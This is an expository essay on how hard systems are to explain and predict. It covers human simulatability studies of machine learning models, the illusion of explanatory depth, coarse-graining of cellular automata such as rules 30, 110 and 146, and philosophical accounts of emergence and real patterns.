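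A person can also simulate correctly without being able to explain the result. Schwartz asked people at what angle water would start to pour from a wide glass and from a narrow one filled to the same level. People who answered from explicit knowledge did very badly. When they closed their eyes and tilted an empty or imaginary glass, they were almost always right. But if they lay down and held the glass sideways, in the same position relative to their bodies but not to gravity, they could no longer do it. They evidently knew something about how liquids behave that they could use but not state.

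### Simulatability

Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) suggests that for a machine learning model to be fully understood, a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time, a property called simulatability. Lipton notes that what counts as reasonable is subjective. It also matters whether the limit applies to the model's size or to the number of steps needed for one prediction. A decision tree, which makes predictions through a series of yes-or-no questions, can contain 1,023 questions and still need only ten of them for any one case. A person could easily follow those ten but could hardly keep the whole tree in mind.

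Simulatability has no standard test. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used multiple-choice questions about a formula's output. It also describes another study that measured how far people's estimates were from a model's actual output. The two methods could easily rank the same models differently, since people may often be slightly wrong but rarely far off.

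In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) measured simulatability by counting correct answers. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the 930 who passed a basic addition test and said they had made a full effort. Each participant saw three models trained on made-up data: a decision tree, a logistic regression and a tiny neural network with three units per hidden layer. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total is high enough. For the logistic regression and the neural network, participants received a worksheet that took them through the arithmetic.

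After working out one answer, participants had to say what the model would do if one input changed slightly. They could see their earlier calculations but had no blank worksheet to redo them. Someone guessing at random would be right half the time on each question and would get both right a quarter of the time.

| Model | Right on the original input | Right on the changed input | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
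| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

When people were asked about a changed input to the network, their answers were not distinguishable from guessing. The worksheet had enabled some people to calculate the network's output without giving them much idea of what it depended on. Asking about a changed input is a better test of whether someone can explain the output than asking them to calculate it.

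Slack and colleagues also counted the operations each model performed. In their example decision tree, each split took three operations and the end of the path took two more, so an input that passed through five splits needed 17 operations and one that passed through ten needed 32. Participants took longer as the number of operations rose, and some spent more than 30 minutes on a neural network.

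The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose for decision trees, but showed no clear trend within the other two types of model. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which led Slack and colleagues to suggest that people may struggle with models of more than 100 operations. They tested no other type of model at that size, so participants may have failed because of the format rather than the length of the calculation. They also cite six studies by Lage and colleagues, with 900 participants in total, in which more complex sets of rules took people longer but did not significantly affect their accuracy. The figure of 100 is therefore a rough guide at best, but a large network performs billions of operations for a single answer, far more than a person could simulate even if the true limit were many times higher.

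### More to look at

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues kept the predictions the same and changed only how people saw the model. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people in all. In the first, 1,250 participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York City. Most had help from a model that used either two or eight features of each apartment. Both models gave the same rounded price for all the ordinary apartments. Some participants saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. After ten practice examples, participants had to guess what the model would predict for new apartments.

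The group that saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's prices best, as the researchers had predicted. In a later, unplanned analysis, the group that saw the eight-feature formula guessed worst, behind even the people who had seen no formula. Those people presumably learned from the practice examples roughly how the model priced apartments. So a complete and correct description can make a system harder to predict if it contains more than a person can use.

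Being able to simulate the model did not make people better at using it. On ordinary apartments, participants who saw the two-feature formula followed the model no more closely than those who saw eight features and no formula, although on average everyone would have done better by accepting its price. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its price was much too high. Participants who could see that figure in the formula corrected the price less than those who could not.

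A second experiment with lower prices gave similar results. In the third, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the fourth, participants saw a note that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between people with and without the formula almost disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the formula had probably given people too much to look at, so they missed the odd combination of rooms. The participants were members of the public, and an estate agent might have noticed the extra bathrooms at once.

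### Tests of explanations, and substitutes for people

For a model too large to calculate by hand, researchers usually test whether an explanation helps people predict the model's answers. In forward simulation, people predict the answer to a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see the model's answer to one input and predict its answer to an altered version. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested five explanation methods in both ways and found clear improvements in only two cases. These were LIME, which approximates a model near a particular input with a simpler one, on tabular data, and the paper's own prototype-based method in counterfactual simulation.

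*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varied how correct the explanations were and gave participants 20 forward simulation trials. General knowledge and visual intuition didn't help, so anyone who did better than chance must have learned something about the AI's decision rule.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people and language models read a language model's explanation of its own answer and tried to predict how that model would answer altered questions. The score is the accuracy with the explanation minus the accuracy without it. Subtracting separates what the explanation adds from what a person already knows, which a single accuracy figure can't do. The score can be near zero because the explanation is useless or because the answers were already easy to predict. It is negative if the explanation misleads people.

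Testing people is slow, so some researchers use another model in place of people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trained a separate model on each type of explanation and compared how well each one predicted the original model. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model used this way can bypass the explanation, for example by getting the right answer because it can do the task itself. Language models also have a different memory from people and don't get tired. Their scores could still be a good substitute for human scores, but researchers have to check this against people each time the task or the type of explanation changes.

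### The feeling of understanding

In all these experiments, people had to produce an answer. Asking them how well they understand something is easier, but much less reliable. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes an experiment in which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this with everyday objects. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale and rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, they gave lower ratings. Rozenblit and Keil called their initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

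People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta, so general overconfidence doesn't fully explain the effect. In *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, Mills and Keil (2004) also studied the effect in young schoolchildren.

One likely cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how it uses radio waves. Because both questions sound the same, a person who can connect the phone may feel able to answer either. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that search engines and AI may worsen the illusion, because people may believe they know whatever they can easily look up.

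Writing an explanation is a good way to find gaps in one's knowledge, but the fall in the ratings measures the size of those gaps only roughly. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports that explaining one thing also exposes the illusion of understanding an unrelated one. If explaining a zipper makes someone less confident that they understand how a toilet works, part of the change must come from a more modest view of their knowledge in general.

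The same mismatch appears in machine learning, where Hase and Bansal found that people's ratings of an explanation did not predict whether it helped them simulate the model. Someone who has read the eight entries of rule 30's table may feel that they understand the rule completely. Asking them to work out the third row would be a better test than asking whether they understand the rule, and asking which cells would change if one starting cell were different would be better still.

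### Judging how complex something is

People seem to be better at judging whether a device is complicated than at judging how well they understand it. *Knowing when help is needed* (Kominsky, Zamm and Keil, 2017) reports three experiments in which adults and children as young as five had a consistent sense of how complex different devices and other causal systems were. This sense was related to when they chose to ask an expert. With age, participants paid more attention to the internal mechanism and less to procedures. The paper proposes that people remember information about a mechanism, such as roughly how much there is to know, even if they do not know how it works.

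That makes the feeling that something is complicated a reasonable guide to when to get help. It does not show that the judgement is correct, since people could all agree and be wrong. For example, someone who judges a cellular automaton by the size of its rule table would have no reason to think rule 30 is harder to predict than rule 90.

Wolfram thinks people mostly judge complexity by eye, and that when we say something seems complex, we usually mean that our visual perception has failed to find a short description of it. He suspects our eyes linger on a complex image to give the brain a chance to find one, and that we lose interest if we find no simple features at all, as with pure noise. This would explain why rule 90 looks complicated when it starts from a random state, since the eye does not find the sum of two distant cells, although the formula for it is very short.

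Wolfram's account fits patterns on a page better than it fits familiar objects. Boger and Keil (2025) ask whether a bicycle or a car is more complex. Most people choose the car because of its inner workings, although the bicycle has the more complicated outline. In five experiments with 780 adults, Boger and Keil found that the complexity of an object's mechanism predicted people's judgements and also affected what they looked at and remembered. People evidently use what they know about an object's inner workings when they judge its complexity. Someone who sees an automaton's pattern without knowing its rule has only the picture to judge from, so their impression that the pattern is complex or simple is weak evidence about the rule.

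### Descriptions that use a person's own concepts

Jean-Louis Dessalles, who developed simplicity theory, turns this dependence on knowledge into a measure. In Dessalles (2008), in *Conceptual Complexity*, the complexity of a thing is the least information with which a particular observer can single it out. If the observer knows that the thing s has a feature f, this is at most about

$$C(s)\le C(f)+C(s\mid f(s))$$

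The first term is the complexity of the concept f, and the second is the complexity of picking out s among the things that fit f. Familiar concepts are less complex. Dessalles suggests estimating a concept's complexity by imagining a person's concepts in a list and taking the logarithm of the concept's position. The concept of a giant panda is less complex than that of an Arabian babbler, for instance, because most people think of the panda sooner.

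His example is the number 131,072, which equals 2¹⁷. There are 900,000 six-digit numbers, so picking one out takes 19.8 bits. Suppose that for someone who likes arithmetic, "power of two" is the 100th most familiar kind of number, so specifying that kind takes about 6.6 bits. Only three six-digit numbers are powers of two, so choosing among them takes another 1.6 bits. The total is 8.2 bits for this person, compared with 19.8 for someone who sees only six digits.

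Dessalles compares this figure with the complexity of generating the thing, which is the information that the world needs to bring it about. A thing is unexpected to the extent that it is easier to describe than to generate:

$$U(s)=C_w(s)-C(s)$$

If a telephone company assigns seven-digit numbers at random, each takes 23.3 bits to generate. But anyone can describe 1234567 in a few bits, so a customer would be surprised to receive it. They would not be surprised to receive 4829163 unless it matched a number they already knew.

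The theory is good at explaining why people notice some things and ignore others. It is less useful for measuring how hard a system is to follow, because it counts the bits in a description and leaves out the work of using it. A person who knows Wolfram's numbering can single out rule 30 with very few bits and still have no idea which cells it will produce. The position of a concept in someone's mental list is also hard to measure. Dessalles mentions web page counts as a substitute but calls this crude.

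### Is it a measure of complexity?

Defining a system as complex to the extent that people cannot simulate it has the drawback that the result depends on the person as much as on the system. Someone who knows the rule can predict how the 999th gear in a chain will turn in a moment, while someone who doesn't has to work through the 998 other gears. Drawing arrows on a diagram or replacing a realistic picture with a schematic one also changes how well people can simulate the same gears.

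Another objection is that people often predict well without simulating anything. They use rules and analogies, or they learn from examples, as the people without a formula did when estimating the model's apartment prices. Simulating a system is also not enough to understand it. Some participants calculated the neural network's output correctly but had little idea how a small change would affect it.

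A defender of the definition can reply that an explanation is always for someone, so a measure of explanation should depend on who that is. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues observe that a regulator who asks why a bank refused a loan may need something different from an engineer looking for an error in the same model. An explanation that only the engineer can follow does not help the regulator, and a score that ignored the audience would not reflect this.

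The reply is convincing for explanations, but it means that a simulatability score is incomplete unless it comes with the participants' training and the notation, tools and time they had. Even then, the score is not a property of the system alone. If one laboratory tests a model on accountants and another tests the same model on schoolchildren, they will probably get different results, and both can be right.

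The hardest question to settle is which tools participants may use. Keil (2010), in *Feasibility of Folk Science*, asks whether ordinary people's theories are detailed enough to make sense of the world, and much of what people achieve with those theories depends on knowing whom to ask. Testing everyone alone and without paper would therefore be artificial. But participants who could run the model on a computer would always give the right answer, even if they understood nothing about it. Slack and colleagues allowed at most a calculator, which spared participants some of the arithmetic but still required them to go through the steps.

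## How the level of explanation changes the complexity

Someone who cannot follow every part of a system may still be able to predict it with far fewer variables. The standard example is a gas. One mole of gas contains about 6 × 10²³ molecules, and a full statement of its state needs three numbers for each molecule's position and three for its velocity, or about 3.6 × 10²⁴ numbers in all. Its pressure follows from a one-line law:

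$$pV=nRT$$

In the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, p is the pressure, V the volume, n the number of moles, T the temperature in kelvins and R a constant, about 8.31 in standard units. For one mole at 300 kelvins in a container of 0.025 cubic metres, the pressure is 8.31 × 300 / 0.025, or about 99,700 pascals, close to normal atmospheric pressure. If a piston halves the volume at the same temperature, we can predict that the pressure will double without tracking individual molecules.

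The law works because its variables are averages over a huge number of molecules. Temperature, for example, is proportional to the molecules' average squared speed. *What is emergence, after all?* (Rizi, 2025) gives the relative fluctuation in temperature as about 1/√N for N particles. That is 10 per cent for 100 molecules, but about one part in a trillion for a mole.

*Mastering Uncertainty* (Sornette, 2025) uses the gas law to argue that Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility is misleading, because behaviour that looks unpredictable at one level of description can be regular at another. This is true of a gas's pressure, but the law doesn't make it any easier to predict where a particular molecule will be in a minute.

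### When a summary has its own rule

Coarse-graining means replacing a detailed description by one that merges many detailed states into one. Anyone can merge states somehow. It is harder to find a summary that a forecaster can run forward without going back to the details. In the case of cellular automata, Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, state an exact condition for this. For every starting row a,

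$$P\big(F^{N}(a)\big)=G\big(P(a)\big)$$

F is one step of the original automaton, P replaces each block of N cells with a single coarse cell, and G is one step of a new automaton on the coarse cells. Running the original automaton for N steps and then applying P (the left side) must always give the same result as applying P to the starting row and then running G once (the right side). A cell can affect only its immediate neighbours in one step, so a block's state after N steps depends only on the starting states of that block and the blocks on either side.

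Most summaries fail this test. Suppose someone groups the cells of rule 30 in pairs and marks a pair 1 if both cells are 1, and 0 otherwise. The rows 00 00 00 and 00 00 10 then have the same summary, 0 0 0. But after two steps the middle pair is 00 in the first case and 11 in the second, so no coarse rule can give both answers from the same summary.

The gas law only has to hold approximately, since physicists accept a small error, but Israeli and Goldenfeld required exact agreement. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they explain that automata lack a small quantity, like 1/√N for the gas, from which to build useful approximations.

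### Rule 146 in blocks of three

Rule 146 looks random from most starting rows and belongs to Wolfram's class 3. Its table has only three arrangements that give a 1:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of centre | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose three adjacent cells are all 1 after a step. Their values depend on five cells from the previous step. Those five cells contain three overlapping arrangements of three cells, each of which must be 111, 100 or 001.

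- If the first is 100, the second starts with 00 and must be 001. The third then starts with 01, which never gives a 1.
- If the first is 001, the second starts with 01 and fails at once.
- If the first is 111, the second starts with 11 and must be 111, and so must the third.

Three adjacent 1s can therefore come only from five adjacent 1s one step earlier, those five only from seven, and those seven only from nine. Conversely, nine adjacent 1s always leave at least seven after one step, then at least five, then at least three. So a block of three cells is all 1s after three steps exactly when that block and the blocks on either side of it were all 1s at the start.

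If we mark each block 1 when all three of its cells are 1, and 0 otherwise, the coarse rule gives 1 for three neighboring blocks marked 111 and 0 for the other seven arrangements. This is rule 128, one of the simplest in Wolfram's class 1.

There are a third as many blocks as cells and a third as many steps, so a forecaster needs only a ninth of the updates. For 3,000 cells over 300 steps, that means 100,000 updates instead of 900,000. Rule 128 also has a formula that gives the result without any updates. A block is marked 1 after t coarse steps exactly when the 2t + 1 blocks centred on it were all marked 1 at the start. At the level of single cells, a run of 301 cells marked 1 loses one cell at each end per step, so 101 remain after 100 steps.

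The drawback is that a block marked 0 could contain any of seven arrangements. For example, a blank row stays blank under rule 146, while a row with a single 1 grows into the nested triangles of rule 90, which spread without end. The two rows soon differ in thousands of cells, but every block in both stays marked 0 forever.

The coarse rule also captures little if the starting row is random. A random block is all 1s, and so marked 1, with probability 1/8. This falls to 1/512 after three steps, because all nine cells in the block and its two neighbours must have been 1 at the start, and to 1/32,768 after six. Almost every block is therefore soon marked 0, while the individual cells go on changing irregularly. Rule 128 is a good theory of long runs of 1s, but it describes almost none of the random-looking behaviour that puts rule 146 in class 3.

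### Detail that fades and detail that spreads

Israeli and Goldenfeld also found a coarse-graining of rule 146 that discards much less detail. A block of six cells has 64 possible arrangements. In two pairs of these, the difference between the arrangements has no effect after a few steps, so merging each pair leaves 62 states. Larger blocks allow more merging, and with 11 cells it can eliminate 652 of the 2,048 arrangements.

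Israeli and Goldenfeld call such detail irrelevant. Removing it saves some work but keeps all the long-term behaviour, so the coarse automaton is as complicated as the original. The move to rule 128 produces a simpler automaton because it also removes relevant detail, which continues to affect later cells but never changes the marks on the blocks. Whether this relevant detail is redundant depends on what the coarse description is for.

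Rule 184 shows how a coarse description can match what people want to know. It models traffic on a one-lane road, where each 1 is a car and each 0 is an empty space. A car moves one place to the right if that place is empty and otherwise stays put. If we group the cells in pairs and record only how many cars each pair contains, we get an exact coarse automaton with three states. Full pairs correspond to traffic jams, empty pairs to open road, and half-full pairs mostly to free-flowing traffic.

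This coarse rule takes about 43 bits to specify, compared with 8 for the original, because its table has 27 entries, one for each combination of three neighbouring pairs with three possible states each. But it needs only a quarter as many updates, and a driver who wants to avoid the jams doesn't need to know the exact position of every car.

### Searching all 256 rules

There is no known method for finding an exact coarse-graining, so one chooses a block size and a way of merging the arrangements, then checks whether they meet the condition. A block of N cells has 2ᴺ possible arrangements, so there are 2 to the power 2ᴺ ways to mark them with 0s and 1s. Two of these are useless because they give every arrangement the same mark. That leaves 14 ways for pairs, 254 for blocks of three and 65,534 for blocks of four.

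Israeli and Goldenfeld tried all of these for the 256 elementary rules. They also used a second method to find coarse rules with more than two states. It merges two arrangements, checks which others must be merged as a result, and continues until the condition holds or everything has merged into one state. Together, the two methods found coarse-grainings for 240 rules, including some in each of Wolfram's four classes. A rule that looked simple never turned into one that looked more complicated.

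Such success is surprising, because a random automaton hardly ever has an exact coarse-graining. When cells were grouped in pairs, about a third of the elementary rules reduced to a two-state rule, compared with about one in 16 million random four-state automata. Israeli and Goldenfeld suggest that Kolmogorov complexity explains the difference. A typical four-state rule takes 128 bits to specify, but one that describes pairs of cells in an elementary automaton can be generated from that automaton's 8 bits and a short program. In tests, they found that rules with shorter descriptions were more likely to have a coarse-graining, but they had no proof that the shorter descriptions were the cause.

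The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants, which swap left and right, 0 and 1, or both. Rule 154 and its variants belong to class 2, so this method can fail even on a rule that behaves quite simply.

Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, used a faster search to extend the results to blocks of up to seven cells. Blocks of seven have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible markings, far too many to try one by one. The program starts by marking one arrangement and works out which marks this forces on others. As soon as it finds a contradiction, it goes back and changes an earlier choice, which eliminates all the markings that contain the same mistake.

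The program found 56 new coarse-grainings with blocks of five or six cells, but none that first appeared at seven. Twenty rules had no coarse-graining to another elementary rule with blocks of up to seven cells: the original 16 and four that Israeli and Goldenfeld had coarse-grained. Song and Grochow presume that those four need larger blocks. The four may instead reduce to coarse rules with more than two states, which the new program did not search for.

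Song and Grochow also describe a search by Magiera and Dzwinel for any coarse-graining of a rule, without specifying the coarse rule in advance. It too reached blocks of seven cells. Nobody has a general method for proving that a rule has no coarse-graining at any block size, so the failure to find one for rule 30 may only reflect the limits of the searches.

### An easy answer that hardly anyone needs

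Rule 110, which can carry out any computation, can be coarse-grained exactly to rule 0, under which every cell becomes 0 after one step. This is possible because rule 110 can never produce the block 01010. Its table gives 0 only for 111, 100 and 000, so the block's middle 0 would have to come from one of these.

- If it came from 000, the 1 to its left would come from 000 or 100, and both give 0.
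- If it came from 111, the 1 to its left would have to come from 011. The leftmost 0 would then come from 001 or 101, and both give 1.
- If it came from 100, the 1 to its right would have to come from 001. The rightmost 0 would then come from 010 or 011, and both give 1.

One can therefore divide the row into blocks of five and label each block 1 if it is 01010 and 0 otherwise. Some blocks may be 1 in the starting row, but all will be 0 at every later coarse step, and the coarse rule forecasts this exactly.

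Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that irreducibility is "not a good measure of physical complexity", because an irreducible system can be predictable to someone who asks coarse questions. They call a system predictable if it is reducible or has a reducible coarse-graining. Rule 110 is predictable by this standard, but the only prediction the coarse rule gives is that a particular block will not appear.

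The same trick works for every automaton that has an impossible block. Israeli and Goldenfeld tested 10,000 rules for each of several numbers of states, and the share with at least one impossible block approached 100 per cent as the blocks grew. Nearly every automaton is therefore predictable in this sense, so the label is almost useless. Of the 56 coarse-grainings Song and Grochow found, 32 are of the same kind, leading to rule 0 or its mirror image, rule 255.

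Rule 30 can't be coarse-grained even to rule 0, at any block size, because no block is impossible. Changing the left cell always changes the result, so anyone can build a predecessor for any block by choosing the predecessor's two rightmost cells and then working out the others from right to left. All 16 failures have an outer neighbour that always changes the result when it changes. Some rules with shortcuts, such as 15 and 90, have one too, but their result is a sum of cells modulo 2 or the opposite of such a sum. The 16 failures are exactly the elementary rules that have such a neighbour and whose result takes neither of these forms.

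Israeli and Goldenfeld knew that the result for rule 110 was trivial, and looked for better examples. One was a universal automaton with 14 states, designed by Albert and Culik. Albert and Culik left some entries in its rule table open, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled these in so that the cell keeps its old value. When its cells are grouped in pairs, the automaton then has an exact coarse-graining with four states in which nothing ever changes. This coarse-graining correctly predicts where three types of lasting structure will be, without following the complicated activity around them. The prediction is much more useful than the one for rule 110, although it depends on how the open entries were filled in.

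Another example combines two automata in one. Each cell contains a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. The digits are easy to predict if one ignores the letters. But the letters never affect the digits, so ignoring the letters just means studying one of two separate systems.

The value of a level depends on how long its rule is, how much work it takes to run and what it can answer. The table compares four levels on a row of 3,000 cells over 300 steps, leaving out the few bits needed to define the summary:

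| Level | Length of rule | Updates | What it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 146, single cells | 8 bits | 900,000 | the value of any cell |
| Rule 146, blocks of three | 8 bits | 100,000, or a formula | which blocks are all 1s |
| Rule 184, pairs | 43 bits | 225,000 | where the traffic jams are |
| Rule 110, blocks of five | 8 bits | none | whether any block reads 01010 |

Israeli and Goldenfeld are right that the difficulty of predicting every cell doesn't determine the difficulty of a coarser question. However, their evidence doesn't show that the questions that matter about irreducible systems are usually easy to answer. It also depends on rule 110 being irreducible, which they infer from its universality. Universality limits how much faster a general method can be, but this limit is weaker than irreducibility in Zwirn's sense.

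They suggest classifying systems by the kind of summary each system requires, for example by whether the summary can treat each block separately. This classification would be more informative, provided that impossible blocks do not count. Sornette goes further and says that irreducibility reflects our failure to identify the relevant variables. Nobody has found such variables for the centre column of rule 30, or shown that they exist.

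### Strict and relaxed standards of prediction

Some philosophers use irreducibility to explain emergence, in which a whole has properties that seem new or surprising given what we know about its parts. According to Mark Bedau, a property is weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and their interactions but we can derive it only by simulation. The position of a ball in a pinball machine apparently qualifies, whereas the position of a pendulum does not, because a formula gives it for any time. Bedau appeals to irreducibility to rule out the possibility that someone will later find such a formula for pinball.

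Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, poses a dilemma for this view. If a prediction has to be exact, complete and valid for all future times, irreducibility may rule it out. But no scientist predicts a natural system that well, so every natural phenomenon would count as emergent. If less perfect predictions are enough, irreducibility no longer rules them out, and whether something is emergent depends on how much error people will accept.

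The argument relies on the accuracy of predictions being a matter of degree. One measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which takes the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives each possible outcome and what happens, adds these up over the outcomes, and averages the totals over all the forecasts. With two possible outcomes, it runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for forecasts that are always certain and always wrong. Someone who is right six times in ten scores 0.48 if they always claim to be 60 per cent sure, and 0.66 if they always claim to be 90 per cent sure. Giving even odds on every cell of rule 30's centre column scores 0.5, while running the rule scores 0. A forecaster who scored between these two would have made some progress without predicting the column exactly.

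Philippe Huneman tried to strengthen Bedau's account by adding that the whole must show stable regularities. On this account, the parts are unpredictable because they are irreducible, and coarse-graining makes the whole predictable. Tabatabaei Ghomi replies that the claim about the parts still requires the strict standard. One could instead call a system more emergent the more coarse-graining it needs, but irreducibility doesn't provide a scale for this. Paul Hovda proposed measuring emergence by the amount of simulation needed, but acknowledged that the amount depends on the formal language and on what counts as a step.

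The first half of the dilemma is convincing for pinball and gases, but less so for automata. Nobody can measure a gas exactly, but we can know the starting row of an automaton exactly, so it is reasonable to ask for exact predictions. A short formula gives them for rule 90, but nobody has yet found one for rule 30. Irreducibility would therefore be a real difference between programs, even if it doesn't distinguish natural phenomena from one another.

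Irreducibility does not rule out useful approximations, but that does not show that any exist. Tabatabaei Ghomi's example of coarse-graining reduces rule 110 to rule 0, which turns every cell to 0. A defender of Bedau could call a property emergent relative to a stated question and margin of error. People would choose the question according to their interests, but whether there is a shortcut to the answer would be a mathematical fact. This approach would give up Bedau's hope that the same phenomena count as emergent for every observer, but others could check claims of emergence.

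People can fail to foresee something for reasons other than a lack of shortcuts. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, notes that physicists knew the laws governing the parts of metals but did not predict superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance. They worked out the theory only after experiments had shown them what to explain. Such a failure shows that the right question is hard to think of, but not necessarily that the answer takes a long computation.

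### Levels that need no help from below

A gas law or a traffic model is useful because one can apply it without rechecking the details at every step. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) treats this as part of what emergence means. The new description "screens off" the microscopic details, so they add nothing essential to the forecast.

Fernando Rosas and colleagues have made this idea precise with three kinds of closure. A level has informational closure if the detailed past does not improve a forecast of the coarse variables for someone who already knows their past:

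$$\Pr(\text{coarse future}\mid\text{coarse past, detailed past})=\Pr(\text{coarse future}\mid\text{coarse past})$$

For example, a cat might move at random between two upstairs rooms and two downstairs rooms. If it has a one-in-four chance of changing floors each minute, whichever room it is in, then once we know its current floor, knowing the room does not help to predict its next floor. But if it leaves the bedroom for downstairs one time in ten and the study four times in ten, knowing the room improves the forecast. McKenzie reports that Rosas and colleagues associate emergence with a scale at which the system is "strongly lumpable". The floors are lumpable in the first case but not in the second.

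A causal state is a group of pasts that give the same forecast. The future of the coarse variables can be forecast from their own past alone or from the full detailed past. The coarse level is causally closed if both pasts give the same causal states. In that case, distinguishing between details that lead to the same coarse state also doesn't help someone control the coarse variables.

A level is computationally closed if merging states of the optimal predictor for the detailed system produces the optimal predictor for the coarse variables. Rosas and colleagues show that informational and causal closure are equivalent for summaries that merge states moment by moment, and that both imply computational closure.

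A computationally closed level is not always informationally closed. If rule 15 starts from a random row, the history of a single cell comes from the cells to its left and looks like a series of fair coin flips, so its optimal predictor has just one state. Merging all the states of any other predictor gives this one-state predictor, so the single-cell level is computationally closed. But it is not informationally closed, because anyone who sees the whole row can predict the cell perfectly.

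The blocks of three under rule 146 and the blocks of five under rule 110 are closed in all three senses. The forecast for the rule 110 blocks is always 0, so a closed level is self-contained but not necessarily useful. A level can also be useful without being completely closed. Krakauer and colleagues mention that economists use unemployment, interest rates and stock prices to predict recessions without following every individual, although the resulting theories are imperfect.

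### Marr's three levels

People who study brains and computers often use levels of explanation that do not come from merging states. In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three. The computational level covers what a system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents information and the steps it takes. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

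At the computational level, a machine that adds two 64-digit binary numbers has a one-line description: the output is the sum of the inputs. The algorithmic level takes a few more lines to describe, since the machine might add the digits from right to left and carry a 1 when necessary. At the implementation level, a standard circuit uses five logic gates per digit, or 320 in all, and a full description would include the transistors in each gate. This description is the longest, but it is the only one of the three that helps a technician find a burnt-out gate.

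A description at the computational level can be longer than one at the algorithmic level. For the telephone directory, describing the method of halving the remaining pages takes a few lines, but stating in full which number belongs to each name takes about 2.3 million bits.

One task can have many algorithms, and one algorithm can run on many kinds of hardware, so we cannot infer what happens at one level from a correct account of the level above. McKenzie gives the example of a gas of weakly interacting particles, which obeys the same law whether one treats the particles as classical or quantum. Deriving the right law from a model of the particles is therefore only weak evidence that the model is correct.

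### Real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked in a 1991 paper, *Real Patterns*, when a higher level describes something that is really there. He answered that a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data that is shorter than listing every bit, whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern.

Dennett illustrated this with striped pictures containing different amounts of noise. Take 900 black or white dots arranged in regular stripes, and then change the colour of some of them at random. The stripes need a short description, and the code must also record which dots changed:

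| Share of dots changed | Bits to record the changes | Saving compared with 900 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | about 73 | about 827 |
| 10 per cent | about 422 | about 478 |
| 25 per cent | about 730 | about 170 |
| 50 per cent | 900 | none |

The saving does not account for the space needed to describe the stripes. The stripes are still a real pattern at 25 per cent noise, even though a forecaster who relies on them will be wrong about one dot in four. They disappear completely at 50 per cent noise.

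Two observers can use different patterns in the same data without either being mistaken. Dennett's main example is the Game of Life. A glider is a pattern that moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so someone who sees one can predict that it will move 1,000 cells in 4,000 steps. Applying the rules to every cell takes far more work. The prediction fails if the glider hits something on the way, so an observer has to decide whether the saved work is worth that risk.

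Dennett's test is good at separating patterns from wishful thinking, but it doesn't account for the work needed to find or use a pattern. The first million cells of rule 30's centre column contain a real pattern by this test, although someone who has only the cells will probably never find it.

### Why this rather than that

The length of an explanation also depends on what the person asking wants to compare. In a story used by the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied, "That's where the money is." The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than leading an honest life, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places.

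The philosopher Bas van Fraassen called the alternatives implied by a question its contrast class. Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who defined simulatability) argued that a good answer gives a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the case where the alternative happened. The answer can leave out everything the two cases have in common, so it can be short even if the full causal history is extremely long.

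Suppose the lid of a sealed gas container blows off. Two questions about the gas at that moment can require different amounts of detail. To explain why the lid came off today rather than yesterday, it may be enough to say that a heater doubled the temperature in kelvins, and so doubled the pressure. But explaining why one particular molecule struck the lid first, rather than another, requires the molecules' positions and velocities.

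The contrast is even sharper in Rule 30. If two runs start with a difference in one cell, the difference moves one place to the right at every step. That is enough to explain why the cell 1,000 places to the right differs between the runs after 1,000 steps. But no known explanation of why that cell is 1 rather than 0 in the first run is much shorter than the calculation itself.

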